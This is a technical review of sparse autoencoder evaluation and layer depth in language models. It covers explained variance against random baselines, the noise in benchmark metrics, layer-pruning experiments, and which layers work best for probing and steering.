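If explained variance measured how well an SAE had found what a model learned, it should be much lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of the trained models and of three random versions. One had all its weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance, another kept only the trained embedding and unembedding weights, and the third was the original model before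 training.

The experiments also included a control that gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word never produced the same input twice.

For each SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features and asked a language model to describe them. The language model then used each description to judge whether tokens marked in other examples activated the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Random versions of the smallest models scored lower. Across many of the models and layers, explained variance was also similar for the trained and random versions, and often much lower for the control.

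A random network can score well because it still gives each word a consistent starting vector. An SAE can then reconstruct much of the activation by detecting individual words, and the resulting features are easy to describe. Features in the random networks did tend to respond to only one or a few words. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of words at deeper layers, but this difference did not show up in explained variance or the interpretability score.

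Some tests do distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,000 features on layer 10 of Pythia-1B and of its untrained version. The SAEs for the trained model did much better on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal (SCR), but only slightly better on automated interpretability. Part of the difference came from the networks themselves, since probes on the full activations were also more accurate for the trained model (94%) than for the untrained one (84%).

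### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, using a trained language model but keeping part of the SAE at or near its random starting values. In the first version, the decoder's directions stayed fixed. In the second, they could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the third, the encoder weights stayed fixed while the decoder learned. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs.

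| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The SAE whose decoder stayed near its random initialization scored as well as the fully trained SAE on RAVEL and almost as well on automated interpretability (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests do not show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance.

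The results for the more strongly randomised SAEs are less impressive than they look, because the baseline scores are well above zero. Random guessing scores 0.5 on sparse probing. An edit that did nothing would also score about 0.5 on RAVEL, which averages a score for changing the chosen fact with a score for preserving the others. The random decoder's 0.554 is barely higher.

The SAE whose decoder is kept near its random start is a weaker test of randomness than the others, because its encoder was free to learn and its decoder can also learn a good deal. A decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature at right angles to that point, while two unrelated directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

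Full training helped on average. Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than the randomised ones in all 30 comparisons, and they scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Explained variance is therefore a very reliable indicator of training, but a large gain in it does not always improve the other scores. For example, letting the decoder move away from its random directions added more than 21 points of explained variance at layer 12, but the resulting SAE did no better at sparse probing.

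### When explained variance is informative

Very low explained variance is a warning, because an SAE cannot provide information that it has discarded. One of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs for Llama 3 8B, which had a random decoder, explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on sparse probing. An SAE with a differently initialised random encoder at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B explained 11.2% of the variance and had the lowest scores in the BatchTopK group on probing (0.609) and RAVEL (0.400).

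An increase in explained variance can also come from finding more features. A dictionary with 4,096 entries cannot give a separate entry to each of SynthSAEBench's 16,384 features. A wider dictionary has room for some of the features the narrow one misses, and capturing them reduces the reconstruction error. Absorption can get worse at the same time, so the wider dictionary may contain more true features but represent some general concepts less cleanly.

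Another question is whether features are stable from one training run to the next. Chanin reports that Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), found that only about 30% of features recur. This seems to suggest that most of a dictionary is arbitrary.

Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Ghosh and colleagues, give a more favourable account. Unstable features carry little of the signal needed for reconstruction or prediction. They also lie within small subspaces that recur across training runs, which suggests that different runs represent the same part of the activations using different directions. Features that jointly rebuild PC1 are an exception, since they can be unstable but very damaging to remove.

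If unstable features contribute little to reconstruction, explained variance does not measure how many of them a dictionary contains. An SAE can also learn to reconstruct activations long before its individual features settle. Ghosh and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of data and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, loss recovered was very close to that of the full-data SAE, but only 29% of features had a strict match in it. With 5 million tokens, loss recovered was modestly lower, but only 2% of features matched.

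### How reliable the tests are

Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, later checked whether its tests give consistent and meaningful results. He ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, and estimated how far apart the scores from two single runs must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise. The threshold was 0.004 for RAVEL, 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.035 for sparse probing with one feature. For TPP with 50 features removed, it was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

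SCR and TPP had more serious problems. When Chanin removed 500 features, both scores fell over the course of SAE training, as though the features were getting worse. On synthetic data with ten features removed, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs, and TPP scores had almost no correlation with how closely a dictionary matched the true features.

This weakens some of the evidence that Matryoshka SAEs have better features, because SCR and TPP are two of the five tests on which they scored best. Their results on RAVEL and sparse probing are more trustworthy, though small differences in probing scores still need to be confirmed with repeated runs. Chanin did not check the fifth test, absorption.

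Noise also weakens the evidence against SAEs. The fully trained SAE beat the one with a random decoder by 0.029 on sparse probing, which is less than Chanin's threshold for comparing two single runs. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which makes the comparison more precise, but a test this noisy can still miss a real advantage. A probing task can also be so easy that good and mediocre dictionaries both score well. On Chanin's synthetic data, probes using 16 features exceeded 99% accuracy on single-feature tasks for almost every SAE, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

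More data makes a probing test much steadier. A version with 113 datasets instead of five had a threshold of only 0.004. But when Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, only seven of 34 measures separated them reliably, and four of those were measures of reconstruction. Researchers can therefore detect small improvements in reconstruction much more easily than they can check whether the features also improved.

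### Why a link within one layer does not apply between layers

The layer with the higher explained variance would not necessarily have the better features, even if better reconstruction always meant better features within a layer. Korznikov and colleagues' results for layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B illustrate this. All four SAEs below are BatchTopK with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
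|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12, fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Layer 12, random encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Layer 19, fully trained | 88.7% | 0.806 | 0.512 |
| Layer 19, random encoder | 56.2% | 0.722 | 0.492 |

Within each layer, the SAE with the higher explained variance does better on both RAVEL and sparse probing, but this doesn't hold across layers. The SAE with a random encoder at layer 12 explains 47.5% of the variance and scores 0.641 on RAVEL, well above the fully trained SAE at layer 19, which explains 88.7%. On sparse probing, the SAE with a random encoder at layer 19 scores the same as the fully trained one at layer 12, despite explaining 29 percentage points less of the variance.

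SAEs compared at one layer all receive the same activations, so differences in their scores come from the dictionaries and noise. Changing the layer also changes what information the activations contain and what the model can still do with it, and explained variance measures neither.

The low RAVEL scores at layer 19 probably reflect the layer more than its SAE. They are all close to 0.5, the score for an edit that does nothing. RAVEL changes the activation at the last token of a name, such as "Paris". By layer 19, the model may already have copied the relevant information to the token where it will write its answer, as Karvonen and colleagues describe for a spelling task. If so, even a perfect SAE at layer 19 would score poorly, because the edit comes too late to affect the answer.

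## What removing whole layers shows about depth

In most language models tested by removing layers, the first layer is indispensable and the last is often important, but many layers in the second half contribute little to multiple-choice accuracy. Removing those same layers can badly damage performance on mathematics and code, so the ranking of layers depends on the task. These experiments, which don't need an SAE, do not show that deeper layers matter more.

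### Deleting a layer or erasing the stream

Deleting layer $k$ removes only what that layer adds to the residual stream, so $x_{k+1} = x_k$ and everything earlier layers added remains. Erasing the whole residual stream ruins the model's predictions at almost any depth, so it does not show which layers matter more.

Erasing the residual stream for a single token is more informative. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) replaced one token's vector with an average vector and measured how much the model's answer changed. On an arithmetic question in Llama 3.1 8B, replacing any token's vector affected the answer until about the middle of the network and had little effect after that. By then, attention had probably copied the useful information to other tokens. The test shows how far into the network a token's vector still affects the answer, but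 not how much any one layer contributes.

Deleting a layer also changes what every later layer receives, and those layers can enlarge or reduce the disturbance, as they do with a splicing error. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, 2024) expected deleting an early layer to do more damage because more layers follow it. Some of that damage comes from giving later layers unfamiliar inputs, so greater damage does not show that the early layer performed a more sophisticated computation.

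### Single layers and the stages of inference

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports an early test in which only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted individual layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. They report that the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, except after some changes at either end of the network. Deleting the first layer left the models highly uncertain about every next token. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2. In the middle, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests the exact order of the middle layers matters little.

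Lad and colleagues propose that a model processes text in four stages. Part of their evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there.

| Stage | Depth | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combine tokens into words and names | Attention favours nearby tokens, and deletion is very damaging |
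| Feature engineering | Rest of the first half | Build up information about the context | Probes improve quickly, but logit-lens predictions barely do |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the midpoint | Turn that information into likely next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Suppress unsuitable tokens and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

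The boundaries between stages are fuzzy, and the pattern is an average over many tokens. If the third stage works like a vote among many components, deleting one layer changes little because the others still produce roughly the same result. So a small effect from deleting one layer does not show that the model could work without all the layers in that stage.

### Removing many layers at once

Gromov and colleagues removed blocks of consecutive layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each block size, they chose the block whose input and output vectors pointed in the most similar directions. They then repaired the model with a small amount of fine-tuning, which they call healing.

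Their main test was MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers each. Accuracy stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers, then fell suddenly to chance. This happened after they had removed about 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. The blocks that changed the stream least were usually deep in the network but did not include the last layer.

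Other measures worsened after far fewer layers were removed. After healing, the next-token loss rose steadily with the number of layers removed. Llama-2-70B's scores on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) fell as soon as any layers were removed. HellaSwag is also multiple-choice, so the format alone does not make a test insensitive to layer removal.

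*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scored each layer by one minus the cosine similarity between its input and output, then removed the lowest-scoring layers. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B without nine of its 32 layers and Llama 2 13B without ten of its 40, with no retraining. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no reading questions, and XSum tests summarisation.

| Test | 7B, intact | 7B, pruned | 13B, intact | 13B, pruned |
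|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.4 | 44.0 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| BoolQ | 71.6 | 74.7 | 82.4 | 62.5 |
| HellaSwag | 71.3 | 53.0 | 74.8 | 66.6 |
| XSum | 19.4 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 17.6 |

The paper's introduction reports a lower MMLU score for the pruned 13B model, 52.2, but the contrast between tasks remains. The smaller model keeps almost all of its exam accuracy but can no longer summarise. In a compressed version of that model, removing nine layers raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8, while MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 43.2% to 43.4%.

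Deep layers tend to matter less, but the last layer is an exception. Deleting it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its MLP raised perplexity to 12.35, while deleting only its attention step raised it to just 7.65. Men and colleagues suggest that this MLP is effectively part of the final token classifier.

### How the task changes the ranking

To answer a multiple-choice question correctly, a model only has to score the right option above the others. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) reports that in four models the answer settles at a particular layer, where accuracy is already comparable to the final layer's. Removing later layers can therefore leave the answer unchanged, even if those layers matter for other text.

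Writing a long answer gives small errors more chances to accumulate. If a model has a 99.9% chance of avoiding a fatal error on each token, it gets through 100 tokens without one about 90% of the time. At 98% per token, that falls to 13%. Men and colleagues suggest that accumulated errors may be why pruning hurts generation more than multiple-choice accuracy.

Accumulated errors cannot be the whole explanation. Gromov and colleagues also had Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and accuracy still stayed fairly flat as they removed layers. Pruning can also damage arithmetic even when the model has to produce only one token.

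In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and tested the model on 200 simple arithmetic questions, checking only the first token of each answer. Deleting a layer near the middle substantially lowered accuracy.

They also tested Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and the most important layers differed between models and tasks. Some early layers in Qwen and some deep layers in Llama were almost dispensable. In Qwen, deleting deeper layers often broke arithmetic, and deleting layer 23 caused many unbalanced parentheses in code. Summarisation mostly survived the loss of a single layer, but it collapsed when Men and colleagues removed nine. Ranking layers by their effect on arithmetic would therefore place middle layers higher in Llama and deeper ones higher in Qwen, while ranking them by their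 effect on summarisation would show little difference between most layers.

Retraining only partly repaired the damage. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned pruned models on mathematics solutions written by the intact models. Llama's GSM8K score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model, and Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. The retraining was limited, so full recovery may still be possible. The results nevertheless show that removing a layer can barely affect performance on one test while substantially lowering it on another.

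The repair method also affects which layers are best to remove. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) evaluated about 53,000 pruned models from four families. Without repair, the best layers to remove were in separate parts of the network, but when a linear map replaced the missing layers, the best choice was one continuous block. A linear map can apparently approximate the combined effect of neighbouring layers, so whether a layer seems necessary depends partly on what replaces it.

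*Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) describes a similar result by Kim and colleagues. In Llama and Qwen models, which layers appear redundant can change substantially with the objective used to identify them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each layer has a fixed importance.

### What the second half contributes

Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time on ten GSM8K problems and measured the effect on the later layers and the output. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed what later layers computed, but it changed the predictions about as much as skipping an earlier one. The layers in the second half seem to make largely independent adjustments to the prediction.

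Skipping a layer only for earlier tokens and measuring predictions for later ones gave a different result. Most layers in the second half had almost no effect on those predictions, while layers in the first half still mattered. One could therefore describe late layers as essential for predicting the next token but nearly irrelevant to predictions further along in the text.

Logit lens predictions started to approach the model's final output at about the depth where layers stopped influencing later tokens. This fits the last two stages that Lad and colleagues propose, in which the model converts information it already has into a prediction.

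Qwen 3 32B doesn't follow this pattern. Its early layers were less important than its late ones, so a rule that always gave deeper layers less weight would be wrong for this model. The early layers seem to work independently, and the model starts combining information across tokens at around layer 40.

Depth can still be useful when individual layers are weak. Across 132 open models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models performed better, even after accounting for layer width. They also trained linear maps between the activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more, smaller steps. This comparison covers only one pair of models.

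*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters underuse their depth, including versions trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning training therefore does not seem to make these models use their later layers much more fully.

### Why additions may shrink relative to the stream

Most current language models are pre-normalised. They rescale the input to each attention or MLP step to a standard size, then add the step's output to the unscaled residual stream. The stream can keep growing, but the additions stay about the same size unless training makes the weights of later layers larger. Csordás and colleagues note that weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, discourages this.

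Suppose the stream going into layer $l$ has a squared length of $l$, and every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Then

$$\frac{\|F_l(x_l)\|}{\|x_l\|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}, \qquad \cos(x_l, x_{l+1}) = \sqrt{\frac{l}{l+1}}.$$

| Layer | Size of its addition relative to the stream | Change in the stream's direction | Its share of the new squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 26.6° | 20% |
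| 16 | 25% | 14.0° | 5.9% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 7.1° | 1.5% |

Men and colleagues derive this kind of growth for randomly initialised models. Training can change it, so the strongest evidence comes from comparing trained models that apply normalisation in different places.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in whether they normalised before each step or after adding its result to the residual stream. In the pre-normalised model, most layers after the first could be removed with little effect. In the other model, deeper layers mattered more and early ones less. This is good evidence that where a model normalises affects how useful its deep layers are, although the models were small and the test was a set of easy multiple-choice science questions.

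Sun and colleagues also deleted single layers from larger pre-normalised models, including Qwen3 and LLaMA2. Removing a deep layer usually had little effect on MMLU, the only performance measure they used. Other experiments show that MMLU can miss serious damage to a model's ability to generate text.

Their mathematical explanation concerns how a layer responds to changes in its input:

$$\frac{\partial x_{l+1}}{\partial x_l} = I + \frac{\partial F_l}{\partial x_l}.$$

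As the stream grows, normalisation shrinks the second term, because the same absolute change is a smaller relative change in a longer vector. The layer then passes changes in the stream through almost unaltered. The proof assumes that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed, which may not hold in trained networks.

Growth of the residual stream does not fully explain differences in layer importance. The simple example predicts that relative contributions decline smoothly with depth, but Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B they stayed fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply near the middle and grew again in the last few layers. Qwen 3 32B is also pre-normalised, yet its late layers matter more than its early ones. A small addition to the stream can still have a large effect if the output is sensitive to its direction.

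Sun and colleagues tried to strengthen deep layers by dividing the normalised input to layer $l$ by $\sqrt{l}$. This slows the stream's growth, and they report better training results in models with up to 7 billion parameters. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no discernible improvement in the later layers' contribution, so a lower training loss alone does not show that this method fixes the problem.

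*LayerRoPE* (2026) tests much deeper networks. Its ordinary pre-normalised models improved up to 256 layers and became worse at 512. Extra layers can therefore keep helping well beyond the depths in most of these removal experiments, even if each one makes only a small change.

### What a deep SAE describes

A residual-stream SAE at a deep layer mostly describes what earlier layers wrote. In the simple example, layer 64 supplies only 1.5% of the squared length of the stream after it. If it also supplies 1.5% of the variance, an SAE trained on that stream could miss the layer's entire contribution and still explain 98.5% of the variance.

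Layers can change what earlier layers added to the residual stream. Csordás and colleagues found that many additions in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B pointed partly against the existing stream, which suggests that those layers were erasing information. In the second half, additions tended to reinforce what was already there. An SAE at a deep layer therefore describes earlier layers' contributions after the layers in between have changed them.

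An SAE can explain a large share of the variance at a layer even when deleting that layer does the model little harm. Delisle and Tan's SAE at the middle layer of GPT-2 explains 99.6% of the variance, mostly because one direction dominates the residual stream. Lad and colleagues found that GPT-2's middle layers were among the least harmful to delete.

Researchers can study a layer's own contribution by training an SAE on its attention or MLP output instead of the residual stream. Explained variance then measures how well the SAE reconstructs that output, but not how much the model's predictions depend on it. In Llama 2 7B, removing the last layer's attention output raises perplexity by only 0.05, and this would be true even if an SAE explained all of that output's variance.

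## Reading and steering with features at different depths

A language model's middle layers are usually the best place to read the topic or sentiment of a text, and in most published sweeps, steering also works best near the middle. SAE features that directly promote particular words mostly appear in the last third of the network. The best depth therefore depends on whether a researcher wants to read the activations or change the output, and on what kind of change they want.

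### Which layers are easiest to read

In *Layer by Layer* (2025), Skean, Arefin and colleagues turned each layer's activations into one vector per text and tested those vectors on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. The models were Pythia, Llama 3, BERT (which learns by filling in missing words) and Mamba (which is not a transformer). In nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

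The comparison slightly favours intermediate layers, because the best of many layers will tend to beat any single layer by chance. But chance would not explain why the best layer is repeatedly near the middle. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layers are too specialised for the training task to serve other purposes well.

In four of the five image models that Skean and colleagues tested, classification accuracy rose until the last layer instead of peaking in the middle. The exception was AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image much as a language model predicts the next token. Skean and colleagues conclude that training a model to predict what comes next causes the middle-layer peak. BERT counts against that explanation, because its middle layers also beat its last even though it does not predict the next token.

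Some information is easiest to find at other depths. Arad and colleagues summarise earlier research that places grammatical information, such as parts of speech, in early layers and meaning in later ones. The last layer is the natural place to read the model's next-token prediction. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 2B, SAE features did better at sparse probing at layer 19 of 26 than at layer 12. In Geneformer, the share of features matching known biology was highest at layer 0.

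### Probes on SAE features

Skean and colleagues used whole activation vectors, so their results show where information is available but not whether an SAE's features capture it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes on SAE features with ordinary probes on whole activations. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or happy tweets. Their main comparison used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers because the ordinary probes did best there.

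For each task, they fitted a classifier, called an SAE probe, to the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They also fitted five kinds of classifier to the full activations, then used performance on a validation set to choose one method per task. They chose SAE probes on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes among the options slightly lowered average performance on new examples. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage with few training examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

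SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes. A higher L0 normally means higher explained variance, so within this layer better reconstruction went with better probing. But Gao and colleagues found that when a probe could use only one feature of a GPT-2 SAE, its performance rose and then fell as the number of active features grew. This may be because an SAE with more active features spreads a concept over several of them, which harms a probe limited to one feature but not one that can combine many.

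*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests how well different methods detect a concept in a text and how well they steer a model towards it. It gives results at two depths in each of two models. Each layer has 500 concepts, taken from Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE features. For every concept, a language model wrote texts that contain it. The test set also includes texts that use a related word in a different sense.

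The simplest method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. The resulting direction serves as both a detector and a steering vector. The table gives AUC scores for detection, where 0.5 is chance.

| Detection method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
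| Difference in means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 |
| SAE feature chosen on training texts | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 |
| Word counts | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 |

Choosing the feature that best separates the training texts, rather than choosing one by its description, raises the AUC by 0.16 to 0.29. Switching layers changes these scores by at most 0.034. Features chosen by description do better at the later layer, while those chosen on training texts do worse.

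Even these small differences may have nothing to do with depth, because each layer has its own list of concepts and some lists are easier than others. For Gemma 2 2B, word counts score 0.022 higher on the layer-20 concepts than on the layer-10 concepts, even though they don't use the model's activations.

### Where steering vectors work best

Steering adds a vector $v$ to the activations at one layer while the model writes, with a multiplier $\alpha$ that sets the strength:

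$$x_l' = x_l + \alpha v.$$

Researchers began testing this intervention layer by layer before they had SAEs for every layer. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky et al., 2024) introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA), which uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the answer shows a behaviour such as sycophancy. The steering vector is the average difference in activations between the two prompts in each pair.

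*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) applies CAA to corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. It measures the vector's steerability at each layer as the slope of the model's preference for the corrigible answer plotted against the multiplier. Steerability was highest in the middle layers, peaking at layer 14 of 26.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested steering at every layer of four models. In three of them, the best layers were roughly 35% to 52% of the way through (layers 11 to 13 in Llama 2, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 and 13 to 15 in Mistral). In Qwen2.5 they were later, at layers 17 to 19 of 28, or 63% to 70%. The best layer depended less on the behaviour than on the model. In Llama 2, it was 11 for survival instinct, 12 for sycophancy and 13 for each of five other behaviours.

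*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports much larger differences between behaviours, using steering vectors restricted to directions where the model's loss has little curvature. The percentage after each layer is the anti-steer rate, the share of cases where steering backfires.

| Behaviour | Best layer, Qwen | Best layer, Llama | Best layer, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 21 (0%) | 16 (50%) | 15 (47%) |
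| Sycophancy | 14 (50%) | 14 (25%) | 19 (59%) |
| Toxicity | 10 (36%) | 20 (63%) | 21 (66%) |
| Refusal | 20 (71%) | 10 (31%) | 8 (25%) |

The best layer for steering refusal is 20 in Qwen and 8 in Mistral, while the best layer for toxicity is earlier in Qwen than in Mistral. But several of these layers still perform poorly in absolute terms. Refusal steering at Qwen's layer 20 backfired 71% of the time, so its ranking as the best layer is weak evidence of where Qwen represents refusal.

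Three other studies from 2026 try to find a good layer without steering at every layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses d′, the distance between two classes' average activations divided by the spread within each class. Steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer. Trying the top three layers raised this to 97% and took 15 steering runs instead of 110. The tests used multiple-choice questions, so the result may not extend to long answers.

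*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) measures whether different examples of a concept point in the same direction. For each concept and layer, the study computes 500 differences between contrasting prompts and averages the cosine similarity between them. Steering at a suitable strength was more likely to work well at layers where this average was high.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applies the model's unembedding matrix to the activations at each layer and measures how well the result separates two concepts before any steering. Across 24 pairs of concepts in five models, the rank correlation between this measure and steering success at different layers was 0.63 to 0.92. In a separate test of changing which entity a model wrote about, steering at the recommended layer worked in Gemma 2 2B and OLMo 2 1B, while steering at the middle layer had no effect in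 either. Corrigibility steering, however, worked best near the middle of Gemma 2 2B, so one model can need different layers for different goals.

### SAE features and simple baselines in AxBench

For steering, Wu and colleagues had a language model score each response 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. They tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and evaluated it on the other half.

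| Steering method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature chosen on training texts | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

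ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains one direction to both detect a concept and steer towards it. All four methods that steer with a direction did better at the earlier layer of each pair (38% or 48% of the way through the model) than at the later one (74% or 77%). The two layers were tested on different lists of concepts, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because prompting, which doesn't depend on a layer, scored slightly higher on the later layer's list in the 2B model and almost the same on both lists in the 9B model.

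Difference in means beat the SAE features at every layer, but its advantage shrank with depth. In Gemma 2 9B, it won 64% of the head-to-head comparisons at layer 20 and 52% at layer 31. The gap narrowed because difference in means got much worse at layer 31, not because the SAE features improved.

Choosing SAE features using training texts greatly improved their detection AUC, but at three of the four layers these features scored slightly lower on steering than features chosen by their descriptions.

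### Features that describe the input and features that change the output

Arad and colleagues make the strongest case for late layers. They argue that SAE features steer badly in AxBench because researchers choose them by the text that activates them rather than by their effect on the output. They use an input score for the first property and an output score for the second.

The input score compares the words that activate a feature with the 20 it promotes most, while the output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes those 20. If the best-ranked of the 20 has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, the output score is the change in $P$:

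$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{intact}}.$$

Gemma 2's vocabulary is so large that even a rank of 5,000 gives a factor of 0.98, so the output score depends almost entirely on probability. A feature scores high if amplifying it makes one of its top words a likely next token.

Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random features at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features between these two regions scored low on both measures.

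The few features that scored high on both tended to promote words that follow the ones they detect. A feature at layer 18 detects "contact", and amplifying it made Gemma 2 2B write "lenses" repeatedly. Another, at layer 13, detects forms of "enter", and amplifying it produced "into".

One test of whether output scores predict steering was to count how many of a feature's 20 words appeared in each steered text of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Using only features from later layers gave part of this improvement, with an average of about 0.8, and selecting those with the highest output scores raised the average to 1.1 to 1.4 again.

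This test favours features with high output scores because it counts the same words that the score is based on. A feature that made the model more polite or more cautious without making it use those 20 words would fail the test and have a low output score. AxBench is a fairer test because a separate language model judges whether the text contains the concept. Arad and colleagues reran it on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features above a given output score.

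| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain from filtering features as two- to threefold, but they measure it against Wu and colleagues' original SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their strictest filter raised their own unfiltered scores by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher than Wu and colleagues' because they sampled different instructions or the judge is unstable.

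The filter also removes the concepts whose features fail it, so the 0.546 is an average over the remaining concepts, while the published scores for other methods cover all 500. Few concepts may remain, because few features in the middle of the network have high output scores.

In these results, the better layer for steering depends on which features researchers use and on details of the evaluation. Layer 31 does better without a filter, while layer 20 does better with the strictest filter and also did better in Wu and colleagues' original test.

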